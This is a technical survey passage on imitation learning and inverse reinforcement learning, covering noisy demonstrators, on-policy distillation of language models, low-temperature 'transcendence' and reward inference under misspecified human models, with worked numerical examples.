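A short argument gives this rate for a deterministic demonstrator. Suppose a candidate policy disagrees with the demonstrator at least once on a fraction p of trips. It fits all n recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). The chance that any such candidate fits them all is therefore at most |Π|e^(−pn), which becomes small once p is somewhat larger than log|Π|/n. On the nine-cell grid, a policy assigns one of four moves to each of eight cells, so there are 65,536 candidates and log|Π| is about 11. About 1,400 recordings then guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the imitator disagrees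 with the demonstrator on at most 1% of trips, whether a trip has 4 steps or 400, though in practice a grid this small needs far fewer.

The horizon H drops out because the argument counts trips that contain a disagreement, not disagreements per step. Until they first disagree, the imitator and the demonstrator are equally likely to follow any given path, so the chance of a disagreement on a trip is the same whichever of them is in control. Older analyses started from the error rate per step and assumed that each error ruined the rest of the trip, which added a factor of H.

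The horizon can still matter indirectly. Regret is proportional to R, the largest possible total reward, and R grows with H if every step can earn a reward. The number of candidates also grows with H if the imitator learns a separate policy for each step. Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, rescaling rewards to keep R fixed. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase regret in these tests. Regret did rise with length when the task was to close brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complex policy.

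### Why a random demonstrator costs more

An imitator needs on the order of R log|Π|/ε recordings of a deterministic demonstrator to bring its regret down to ε, but up to σ² log|Π|/ε² recordings of a random one. Here ε is the permitted regret, not the hidden cost ε(s). The variance σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices change the reward it can expect.

Suppose a fork appears on 1% of trips, and a wrong turn there reduces the reward by 1. An imitator that hasn't learned which way to turn could have a regret of 0.01. The fork appears in about one of every 100 recordings, and if the demonstrator is deterministic, one recording of the fork is enough to learn which way it turns.

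Now suppose the fork appears on every trip and the demonstrator turns left about half the time. One direction earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, but the imitator doesn't know which. To keep its regret near 0.01, it has to estimate the frequency of left turns to within about one percentage point. The typical sampling error with n recordings is 0.5/√n, so this takes about 2,500 recordings. Since σ² is 0.25 here, σ²/0.01² gives the same number. If both directions earned the same reward, σ² would be zero and the exact frequency wouldn't matter.

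Foster and colleagues proved that the slower rate is unavoidable in general, even if the imitator can question the demonstrator during training. They note a partial exception when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table. Average regret can then fall as 1/n, because runs in which the imitator does better than the demonstrator offset runs in which it does worse. Regret in an individual run can still be as large as the slower rate implies.

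A model can need fewer labelled examples when its prediction target is less random. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict an action from the states before and after it. On a grid with deterministic moves, the next cell usually reveals the move, even if the demonstrator chose it at random. Morin and colleagues argue that this is one reason such models often need fewer labelled actions than cloning. The approach also needs many recordings without action labels.

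### When one mistake spoils the recording

Sriraman and colleagues study a harder problem. They train the imitator on recordings of the noisy policy (1 − η)π* + ην but judge it against the clean policy π*.

They begin with an imitator that knows both the noise rate η and the noise distribution ν. It adds this noise to every candidate policy and chooses the candidate whose noisy version best fits the recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ, its distance from the clean demonstrator is at most a constant times

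(1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^−(H+2) · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The number κ limits how many times as often the noise picks an action as the candidate policies do, counting only actions that those policies sometimes take. For deterministic policies, κ = 1. Without such a limit, the dependence on the horizon is still exponential, and the number of recordings also grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is now the permitted distance from the clean demonstrator.

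Compared with clean recordings, the main change is the factor (1 − η)^−(H+2), which multiplies the number of recordings needed.

| Noise rate η | H = 4 | H = 31 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 5.4 | about 190 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | about 1,600 | about 8 billion |

Noise does little harm when η is well below 1/H. At η = 0.2, the chance that noise affects none of the 31 steps is 0.8³¹, or about one in a thousand.

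The proof that the exponential factor is unavoidable uses what is essentially a corridor of H rooms. In each room, one action leads to the next room, and any other drops the robot into a pit for the rest of the episode. Two possible demonstrators behave identically except in the last room. In the earlier rooms, whenever noise replaces the demonstrator's action, the replacement is a wrong action.

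The clean demonstrator always reaches the last room, so the imitator must know what to do there. A noisy demonstrator reaches it with probability (1 − η)^(H−1), which is about one in 800 for η = 0.2 and H = 31. All the other recordings end in the pit and look the same whichever demonstrator produced them. When noise occurs in the last room, it picks between the two actions at random, so the action recorded there is right only 90% of the time. A better algorithm cannot help, because the recordings that end in the pit contain no information about what to do in the last room.

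*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) showed that imitation from fixed recordings can require prohibitively many samples when the demonstrator's feedback is noisy. To address this, it proposed an imitator that selectively queries the demonstrator.

### Asking about the states the imitator reaches

Suppose the imitator walks the corridor itself and asks the noisy demonstrator in each room what it would do. The imitator records the answer as a label but doesn't have to act on it, so a wrong answer no longer drops anyone into the pit, and the imitator can ask again on its next trip. In the last room, each answer is right 90% of the time, so the majority of nine answers is right more than 99.9% of the time. An imitator that starts with no knowledge can work out the rooms in order, with a few trips for each, so the number of trips grows roughly in proportion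 to the length of the corridor rather than exponentially.

Sriraman and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the imitator's answers, with the known noise added, are close to the demonstrator's noisy answers on the states the imitator visits, then the clean policies are also close. The conversion factor is (1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)². At η = 0.2, (1 − η)^−2 is about 1.6, while the corresponding factor for fixed recordings of 31 steps is about 1,600. Fixed recordings add a factor of (1 − η)^−H because the noise must leave the whole recording unchanged.

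Their algorithm, NAIL, starts by giving every candidate policy equal weight. In each round it acts according to the weighted mixture, asks the demonstrator for an action at every state it visited, and gives more weight to candidates that assigned those actions high probability. After the last round, it returns the mixture from a randomly chosen round.

| Setting | Demonstrator | Trajectories needed, up to a constant |
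|---|---|---|
| Fixed recordings, noise known | deterministic | (1 − η)^−(H+2) · log\|Π\| / ε |
| Queries, noise known | any in Π | H² · log\|Π\| / ((1 − η)² ε²) |
| Queries, noise unknown but limited | deterministic | log\|Π\| / ((1 − α(1 + ρ))² ε) |

The H² in the middle row may be higher than necessary, since the best lower bound grows only in proportion to H. Another method, which tests the candidates against each other, removes the extra factor of H, but its bound grows with |Π| instead of log|Π|. On the nine-cell grid, this factor is 65,536 instead of 11.

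When the noise is unknown, mistakes can look like deliberate choices. If a demonstrator answers "up" 80% of the time and "right" 20% of the time, it might always intend to go up but sometimes make mistakes, or it might deliberately vary its route. The imitator can't tell which, however many answers it sees. Sriraman and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator would be deterministic without noise, that the noise rate is at most α, and that the noise never picks any one action with probability above ρ. The imitator needs to know α and ρ, but not the noise itself.

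If α(1 + ρ) < 1, the intended action is more common than any particular mistake. When noise is spread evenly over four moves, ρ is 0.25, so this condition holds for any α below 0.8. Under these assumptions, the number of rounds doesn't depend on the horizon.

### Sums and school mathematics

Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas on language models, where the state is the text so far and an action is the next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol). The demonstrator is a "teacher" model and the imitator is a "student" model. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as a method in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token given the text before it. A token scores well if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does.

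Standard on-policy distillation samples the student's tokens at random from its probabilities. The versions of NAIL in these experiments have the student write its most likely token at each step, which keeps its random errors out of the text. These versions also train by gradient descent instead of reweighting a list of policies. Each method has a forward variant, which trains the student to predict tokens sampled from the teacher, and a reverse variant, which scores tokens sampled from the student.

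The synthetic task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running total after each one. At each step, the noisy teacher had a 0.2 probability of replacing its answer with a random digit. After its first wrong total, all its answers were random. About one recording in a thousand had no noise at any step, but because a random digit is right one time in seven, about 2.9 in a thousand were free of errors.

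Cloning learned fastest from a clean teacher. Both NAIL variants reached perfect accuracy with the noisy teacher, while cloning and both standard forms of distillation had learned nothing from it after more than a million examples.

The noise was deliberately severe, but on average about five running totals were correct before the first error. The 3 million recordings therefore held roughly 14 million good labels and some 79 million useless or wrong ones. Because the rule for adding is the same at every step, a learner that could find the first error and discard everything after it would have had plenty of examples. Cloning failed here because bad labels far outnumbered good ones, whereas in the corridor the crucial labels are almost entirely missing.

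Sriraman and colleagues also varied the number of terms from 3 to 31 and the noise rate from 0 to 0.2. The NAIL variants were stable in almost every setting, but cloning deteriorated when sums were long and noise was heavy. In some intermediate settings, mild noise helped cloning, perhaps because the student then saw states that a perfect teacher never reaches. Some roboticists add noise when recording demonstrations for this reason.

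The other test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student was one with 270 million. The researchers made the teacher noisy by raising its temperature, which flattens the probabilities it draws tokens from. The teacher solved 59.89% of problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4, where it often produced gibberish. The student solved 9.09% before training.

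With the temperature-1 teacher, every online method beat cloning, and the forward variants reached about 40%. The result that cloning is optimal with clean recordings assumes that the student can represent the teacher's policy. This student was much smaller than the teacher, so the two findings are consistent. With the temperature-4 teacher, cloning and both standard forms of distillation ended at 0%. The main text describes only the reverse NAIL variant as effective, but the appendix reports that both NAIL variants exceeded the student's initial 9.09%.

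Temperature noise is milder in one respect than the noise in the theorems, because flattening the probabilities leaves their order unchanged. The reverse variants use the teacher's probabilities directly, so they still had access to its ranking of tokens, whereas cloning used only samples. But standard reverse distillation used the same kind of score and still failed, which suggests that how the student generated its text also mattered.

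### Teachers in unfamiliar territory

The theorems use the same noise rate η in every state, but a real teacher may be less reliable in states that only the imitator reaches. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) models the teacher as noisier on text it would be unlikely to write, and derives conditions under which training on text closer to the teacher's own gives a better guarantee for each update.

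*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that when teacher and student differ a lot, the student's answers grow longer during on-policy distillation and drift away from anything the teacher would write. The teacher's advice on the later tokens can then be useless or harmful. For both pairs of models in that comparison, training on student text collected in advance worked better than both standard on-policy distillation and training on the teacher's own text. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise found that the strongest teacher was not always the best, since a large gap between teacher and student could turn the teacher's feedback into noise.

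It is also unclear how much students learn from the teacher's exact answers. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) split the training text by whether it contained noisy teacher signals. Students trained only on text with noisy signals, only on text without them, or on all of the text reached similar performance in a similar number of steps. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with matching the teacher.

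*On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* found that deliberately degrading the student's text improved standard distillation, although having a separate, worse model write the text helped more. This seems to conflict with the addition task, where text made of the student's most likely tokens had an advantage because any student error made all the teacher's later answers random.

### When states recur

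In the corridor, each room appears at most once per trip and a mistake is permanent, which both make imitation harder. A small grid can avoid both problems. Suppose a demonstrator walks clockwise around the eight outer cells of the nine-cell grid for 31 steps, with no mud, no target and deterministic moves. If it slips into the centre, it returns to the outer ring and continues. With η = 0.2 and noise spread evenly over the four moves, it makes the intended move 85% of the time.

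Only about 0.6% of recordings have no wrong moves, so in a set of ten, every recording will probably include at least one wrong move. But the ten recordings contain 310 labelled moves, or roughly 38 for each outer cell, and about 32 of those 38 are right. An imitator that takes the most common move in each cell will almost certainly recover the whole intended route, without being given the noise rate.

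This is compatible with the exponential lower bound, which shows only that some environments are this hard. Averaging works on the small grid because the policy is the same at every step, the noisy demonstrator keeps returning to the cells that matter, and the intended move is the most common one in each of them. A pit that trapped the robot after one wrong move would prevent these repeated visits. In a large grid or a long text, the exact state may hardly ever recur, so the imitator needs a model that can identify similar states to average over instead.

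### Doing better than the demonstrators

An imitator cannot outperform a noisy demonstrator by averaging if it reproduces the recorded frequencies. On the loop, a cloner that draws moves from its learned probabilities makes the same mistakes as the demonstrator and completes 31 steps without a wrong move 0.6% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales them to sum to 1. This raises the probability of the intended move from 85% to about 99%, and the share of runs without a wrong move to about 73%.

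*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analysed this effect for one or several demonstrators. If a model samples from the average of their action probabilities, its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best demonstrator's. But at a low enough temperature, sampling approaches a majority vote. The paper proved that such low-temperature sampling beats a single demonstrator who sometimes chooses at random, and a group whose members are each reliable on different inputs and guess elsewhere. The proofs assume unlimited training data that cover every input, which excludes the corridor's problem of decisions that the recordings almost never show.

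"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" tests the claim in its title by training 50-million-parameter models on human chess games from Lichess, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the improvement from lowering the temperature came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until one serious blunder.

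The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues put this down to less diverse data, since a vote helps only when players make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later called removing such mistakes "skill denoising" and distinguished it from selecting the right expert for each input and from generalising beyond what any expert knows.

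An imitator can also beat a noisy demonstrator by practising. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tested a method that combines imitation with exploration on the game BeamRider, with random actions replacing between 1% and 50% of the demonstrator's choices. The imitator outscored the demonstrator at every noise level, with mean scores of 12,353 at 1% noise and 10,735 at 50%. Because the imitator explored the game as well as studying the recordings, these scores do not show how much averaging alone contributed.

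Averaging cannot remove a mistake that most demonstrators share. If most chess players fall for the same trap, a majority vote over their moves selects the same mistake. Averaging also doesn't help with hidden cost noise, such as the unseen gravel, because every recording then shows the same route.

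## Inferring a reward from imperfect demonstrators

A demonstrator's mistakes mostly hinder an imitator that copies actions, and in the worst environments they make the number of recordings needed grow exponentially with the horizon. But an imitator that infers a reward can learn from these mistakes. If a driver often takes the slower of two routes but never drives down a flooded street, then taking the slower route probably lowers the reward only slightly, while driving down the flooded street lowers it a lot. This inference requires a roughly correct model of how the demonstrator makes mistakes.

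### What a mistake reveals

A single decision by a Boltzmann demonstrator is enough to show how much its mistakes reveal. Suppose action A is worth Δ more than action B. The demonstrator picks A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where β measures its reliability. The imitator knows β and has to estimate Δ, whose true value is 1.

The Fisher information of a choice measures how much it helps with this estimate. It is the expected square of the rate at which the log-probability of the observed choice changes with Δ. That rate is β(1 − p) when the demonstrator picks A and −βp when it picks B. Weighting the squares by how often each choice occurs gives

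p · β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) · β²p² = β²p(1 − p).

After n choices, the typical error in the estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of n times this information.

| β | Probability of picking A | Information in one choice | Choices for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time | Choices to estimate Δ to within about 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 0.02 | about 120 | about 4,500 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 11 | about 510 |
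| 3 | 95% | 0.41 | 1 | about 250 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 1 | about 22,000 |

At β = 10, one choice is enough to learn that A is better. But the imitator can only judge how much better from how often the demonstrator picks B, which happens about once in 22,000 choices. At β = 0.3, the choices are so close to random that they reveal little about which action is better or by how much. Choices give the most information about the size of the difference near β = 2.4, where the demonstrator picks the worse action about 8% of the time.

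A deterministic demonstrator, the easiest kind to copy, is therefore a poor one for inferring a reward. An observer cannot learn the size of Δ from its choices, and that size matters when a new task forces a trade-off. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) concludes more generally that an observer can recover the full reward only if the demonstrator gives some sign of its preferences among suboptimal actions. The theory in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also doesn't cover deterministic demonstrators, because it relies on the demonstrator's randomness to identify the reward.

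The imitator may also assume the wrong β. Choices depend only on the product βΔ, so an imitator that assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1 will infer a gap Δ half its true size. If it makes the same mistake everywhere, it halves every reward and the best policy stays the same.

### Demonstrators with systematic biases

People's mistakes are often systematic. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with various biases and measured how well a learner could infer their rewards. They modelled each bias as a change to one part of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. A Boltzmann demonstrator chooses noisily instead of always taking the best action, an optimist inflates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted demonstrator ignores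 rewards more than a few steps away.

The first test used 20 randomly generated decision processes, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner knew the exact type and strength of the demonstrator's bias. It computed the probability of each possible reward from 3, 15 or 30 recorded steps. With enough data, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses led to better inference, at some strength, than perfectly rational behaviour did. Optimism worked best, followed by a belief that outcomes are more random than they are, and then by Boltzmann noise with β = 10.

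A driving simulation shows why a bias can help a learner infer the reward. A car had to merge into a lane between two others, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their weight. The learner's log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true weight) was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 expected from guessing among the four weights. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they placed enough weight on speed. For these drivers, the log loss fell to 0.690, about the same as guessing between two weights.

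Chan and colleagues also proved that a Boltzmann demonstrator's policy can identify the reward even when a rational demonstrator's policy reveals nothing about it. Suppose one action earns nothing and the other earns some positive whole number. A rational demonstrator always takes the second action, whatever the number is, but a Boltzmann demonstrator takes it with a slightly different probability for each number, so its policy identifies the number exactly. The proof assumes the learner knows the exact policy, which in practice would take unlimited recordings. At β = 10, a learner would need many thousands of choices to distinguish even fairly different rewards.

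These results all depend on the learner having the right model. Chan and colleagues found that when the learner assumed Boltzmann noise but the demonstrator had some other bias, inference could be worse than ignoring the recordings and keeping the initial beliefs. In one grid, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a small reward nearby because it cannot see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other. Learners that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than those that assumed Boltzmann noise.

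The Boltzmann model is also an odd description of a person with limited abilities. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that a perfectly Boltzmann demonstrator would have to know the exact value of every action to make each mistake at the right rate.

### When the noise model is slightly wrong

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-action example has β = 10 but sometimes gets distracted and picks B in 1% of choices instead of 0.005%. A learner that assumes pure Boltzmann noise with β = 10 will infer a gap of ln(99)/10, or 0.46, less than half the true gap of 1. If a demonstrator with β = 1 picks B one percentage point more often than the model predicts, the inferred gap is still 0.95. The inference is more fragile for the near-perfect demonstrator because its rare mistakes carry almost all the information about the gap, and even a little unmodelled noise can produce errors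 that far outnumber them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found a condition under which small modelling errors cause only limited damage. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2/c) × (divergence between the real and assumed policies).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c is a lower limit on how sharply the log-probability of each action curves as the reward parameters change. In the two-action example, this curvature is β²p(1 − p), which is also the information in a choice. If Δ ranges from −1 to 1, the multiplier 2/c is about 10 at β = 1 and about 440 at β = 10. The bound is linear in both cases, but at β = 10 it guarantees little unless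 the policies are extremely close.

The condition, called strong log-concavity, fails when an action can stop being the best choice and then become best again as a reward parameter increases. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up from the centre is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also assume that a single reward fits the recordings best.

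Without log-concavity, an arbitrarily small modelling error can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any set of recordings with continuous actions, such as steering angles, Hong and colleagues construct a demonstrator that is almost identical to the learner's model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They raise the demonstrator's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, and only under its true reward. The intervals are so small that the two policies barely differ overall, but every recorded action falls inside one. A real person is unlikely to deviate from the model in exactly those places, and Hong and colleagues regard the construction as a worst case that would rarely occur in practice.

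Their experiments support this view. On three 8 × 4 grids where 30% of moves did not go as intended, demonstrators either underestimated that risk or cared too little about later rewards. Small differences between the real and assumed policies led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and cloned a policy from the pooled recordings to stand in for a human demonstrator. As they moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred landing site fell.

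#### A more pessimistic result

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which modelling errors a learner can tolerate if it has unlimited recordings. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise can tolerate only a wrong β if it needs to rank every policy correctly. If it only needs to find the best policies, it can tolerate any demonstrator that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator has no guarantee under any modelling error.

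Skalse and Abate (2024) later asked, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, whether small errors at least lead to small mistakes. They proved that this is not guaranteed for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, if the learner considers every reward function of a given size. In the two-action example with β = 1, a demonstrator picks A 50.025% of the time if A is better by 0.001, and 49.975% of the time if B is better by the same amount. A minute error in the observed frequencies can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

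How serious this is depends on how one measures error. Skalse and Abate use a distance that ignores the overall scale of a reward and measures how differently two rewards rank policies, so a complete reversal counts as the largest possible error. By the distance that Hong and colleagues use, the two rewards are nearly identical. Skalse and Abate object that such a distance can be tiny even when two rewards rank every policy in opposite orders. In the example, though, the reversal lowers the imitator's reward by only 0.001 per choice. A reversal is disastrous only if such small differences separate good behaviour from bad.

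The two papers also seem to disagree about discounting. Hong and colleagues bound the change in behaviour that a slightly wrong discount rate can cause, while Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the rate can lead to a badly wrong reward. Suppose a learner assumes a discount rate of 0.99, which means that each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before. Suppose also that the robot may get a bonus of 990 for entering a certain cell and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. If the robot leaves on the next step, the penalty counts as 990 at the time it enters, so the two cancel and the learner can't tell whether they are part of the reward. If the true rate is 0.98, the penalty counts as only 980, and each such visit gives a net reward of 10, which could outweigh everything else.

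The learner in the grid experiments could not make this mistake because it estimated only one number, the reward at the goal, and could not add bonuses and penalties elsewhere. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction does not exclude the true reward. They prove a similar result for slight errors in the transition probabilities.

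### A bound in place of a noise model

With several demonstrators, a learner can try to estimate each one's noise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) gives each demonstrator its own β and its own bias in the reward weights, and fits these together with the shared true weights. Demonstrators with a higher β have more influence on the shared weights. The fit is not unique, since adding a vector to the shared weights and subtracting it from every demonstrator's bias leaves the predictions unchanged.

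Another approach replaces the noise model with a known limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses. The learner keeps every reward consistent with all the limits, and these rewards form the feasible reward set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studied the case where one demonstrator is optimal and the others are not. Suppose two actions, A and B, have rewards between 0 and 1, and the optimal demonstrator picks A. This rules out the half of all possible reward pairs in which B is better. If a second demonstrator picks B and loses at most 0.1, then A can be better by at most 0.1, and only 9.5% of all pairs remain. The second demonstrator helps because it acts differently from the first and its loss is tightly limited. If it had also picked A, or if its limit had been 1, it would have ruled out no further pairs.

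In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) extended the method to cases where every demonstrator is suboptimal. They require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, so with two actions, A and B, A's advantage over B can be anything from −1 to 1. Suppose the first demonstrator picks A 90% of the time and loses at most 0.1 on average compared with always picking the better action. If B were better by g, this demonstrator would lose 0.9g, so B can be better by at most 0.11. A second demonstrator always picks B and loses at most 0.3, so A can be better by at most 0.3. A's advantage must therefore lie between −0.11 and 0.3. Together, the two demonstrators rule out about 80% of the original range, even though the second is wrong every time if A is better.

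A maximum-entropy learner can go wrong on the same recordings. If it pools equal numbers of choices from the two demonstrators, 45% of the choices are A. With β = 1 for both, it infers that B is better than A by 0.2, which the first demonstrator's limit rules out. Kim and colleagues proved that giving weaker demonstrators a lower β in advance doesn't solve the problem in general, since enough of them can still outweigh a nearly optimal one. In the feasible-set method, a demonstrator with a loose limit has little effect however often it appears.

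But the limits have to be correct. If the second demonstrator's limit were 0.1 and A were actually better by 0.25, the learner would rule out the true reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, starting loose and gradually tightening. They leave better ways of choosing the limits to future work.

#### When the set shrinks to the right rewards

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards, because it only adds a constraint. The set shrinks exactly when, under some reward still in it, the new demonstrator loses more than its limit. Shrinking doesn't by itself mean that the set closes in on rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, and Kim and colleagues give two conditions for that. They measure how far the set is from this goal by the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward left in the set.

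The first condition is that some weighted mix of the demonstrators visits states and takes actions with nearly the same frequencies as the optimal policy. The mismatch is then at most the distance between the two sets of frequencies plus the mix's average limit.

The second condition needs no demonstrator close to optimal. Take any reward under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. Some demonstrator has to expose it, in the following sense. There must be a reference reward that makes the optimal policy optimal and under which this demonstrator's loss is already within δ of its limit, ε. Moving from the reference reward to the wrong one must also increase the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator. Under the wrong reward, the demonstrator's loss is the sum of three parts:

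- the optimal policy's own loss, which is more than δ;
- the demonstrator's loss under the reference reward, which is at least ε − δ;
- the increase in the optimal policy's lead, which is positive.

The total exceeds ε, so the learner discards the wrong reward. If the learner can discard every such reward this way, the mismatch is at most δ. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough, but nobody can check the condition from the recordings alone, because it depends on the optimal policy, which no one has demonstrated.

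### Twenty portals

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with deterministic moves, a random starting cell and a goal in one corner. Twenty portals each lead from an entrance to an exit elsewhere, and a fifth action, "in", takes the robot through. The optimal policy takes the right action at every entrance. A demonstrator walks as if the portals it doesn't know weren't there.

In the easier case, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to the twentieth, which knows them all and is optimal. In the harder case, each demonstrator knows only one portal, different from the others', so additional demonstrators cover more portals but are no better than the earlier ones. The experiment used 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator and was repeated on 20 random maps. The score is how much the optimal policy loses under the inferred reward,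 so lower is better.

| Data | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each demonstrator knows one more portal than the last | feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each demonstrator knows one portal | feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy learner hardly improves in the harder case because it fits the pooled behaviour. With twenty demonstrators, only one knows any given portal, so walking past is by far the most common behaviour at every entrance. In the easier case, an average of 52.5% of demonstrators know each portal, and the learner does improve.

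The comparison does not test methods that estimate β, such as that of Beliaev and Pedarsani, because the maximum-entropy learner had β fixed at 1 for every demonstrator. The score is also incomplete, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal and would therefore get a perfect 0. The feasible-set method avoids this by picking the reward in the set that gives the demonstrators the largest lead over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. But the score does not measure how well a robot trained on the chosen reward would perform.

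This choice of reward probably explains much of the success. The researchers set every demonstrator's limit to 0.1, so the guaranteed bound on the mismatch can't be lower than 0.1, yet the measured scores were 0.002 and 0.043. The guarantee covers even the worst reward in the set, and the method evidently picked a much better one.

The baseline policy matters even more in the paper's second experiment, which used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The task was to solve arithmetic problems by calling up to five tools, such as "add" and "divide", in the right order. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers measured how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. With the feasible-set method, it did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. With maximum entropy,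 the average was 32.3%, which is worse than chance. However, the baseline answers for the feasible-set method had "unknown" in place of every tool. This gave the method a direct signal, which the maximum-entropy learner lacked, that writing "unknown" was bad.

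## When actions have random outcomes

Unlike a wrong action, an unlucky slip is evidence about the floor, not the demonstrator. An imitator's own slips carry it into cells that the recordings don't cover. Slips in the recordings also make it hard to separate the demonstrator's choices from luck, so some methods copy chance events as if the demonstrator had intended them, or infer a taste for risk that the demonstrator doesn't have.

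### One recording on a slippery grid

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared a cloner with an online learner, which can practise in the environment, on a 9 × 9 grid. The robot starts in one of the four cells nearest the bottom-left corner, and each step in the top-right corner pays 1. An episode lasts 20 steps. The matching probability is p, and slips are spread evenly over the other three neighbours. Both imitators get the same single recording, in which the demonstrator earned a reward of 8, so 12 of its 20 steps earned nothing. (The nearest starting cell is 14 moves from the corner cell itself, which leaves too few steps to earn 8, so the rewarded corner presumably covers several cells.)

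In a cell on the recorded path, the cloner repeats the demonstrator's action. Everywhere else it picks one of the four moves at random.

The online learner keeps two tables that start at zero. One holds a reward for each state-action pair, and the other holds an estimate of the total reward that follows from that pair. When the learner encounters a pair that appears in the recording, it sets that pair's reward to 1. All other pairs stay at 0. The learner never receives the real reward. It updates its estimates from these invented rewards as it moves around, a method called Q-learning. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores.

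Li and colleagues tested matching probabilities of 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, with five random seeds and ten evaluation episodes per seed. Both imitators earned more reward as moves became more reliable, and the online learner beat the cloner at every probability.

In these runs, the online learner benefited from a reward table that held one value for each block of 4 × 4 cells. In a separate test at p = 0.65, the learner's lead over the cloner largely disappeared when each cell had its own value. Li and colleagues do not explain how the demonstrated pairs set the value of a whole block.

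### What happens after a slip

Suppose the recorded path neither touches itself nor runs along a wall. Each cell in the middle of the path then has two neighbours on the path, the previous cell and the next one, and two off it. The cloner aims for the next cell, so each step takes it off the path with probability 2(1 − p)/3.

| Matching probability | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
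| Chance that 12 moves in a row go as intended | 3% | 0.6% | 0.08% | 0.007% |
| Chance of leaving the path at each step | 17% | 23% | 30% | 37% |
| Average number of steps until the cloner leaves | 6 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Average progress of a perfect planner in 20 steps (cells) | 13.3 | 10.7 | 8 | 5.3 |

Once the cloner is off the path, the matching probability doesn't affect where it lands, because the cloner aims in a random direction and is equally likely to reach each neighbouring cell. It returns to the path only by chance, and may leave again after a few steps.

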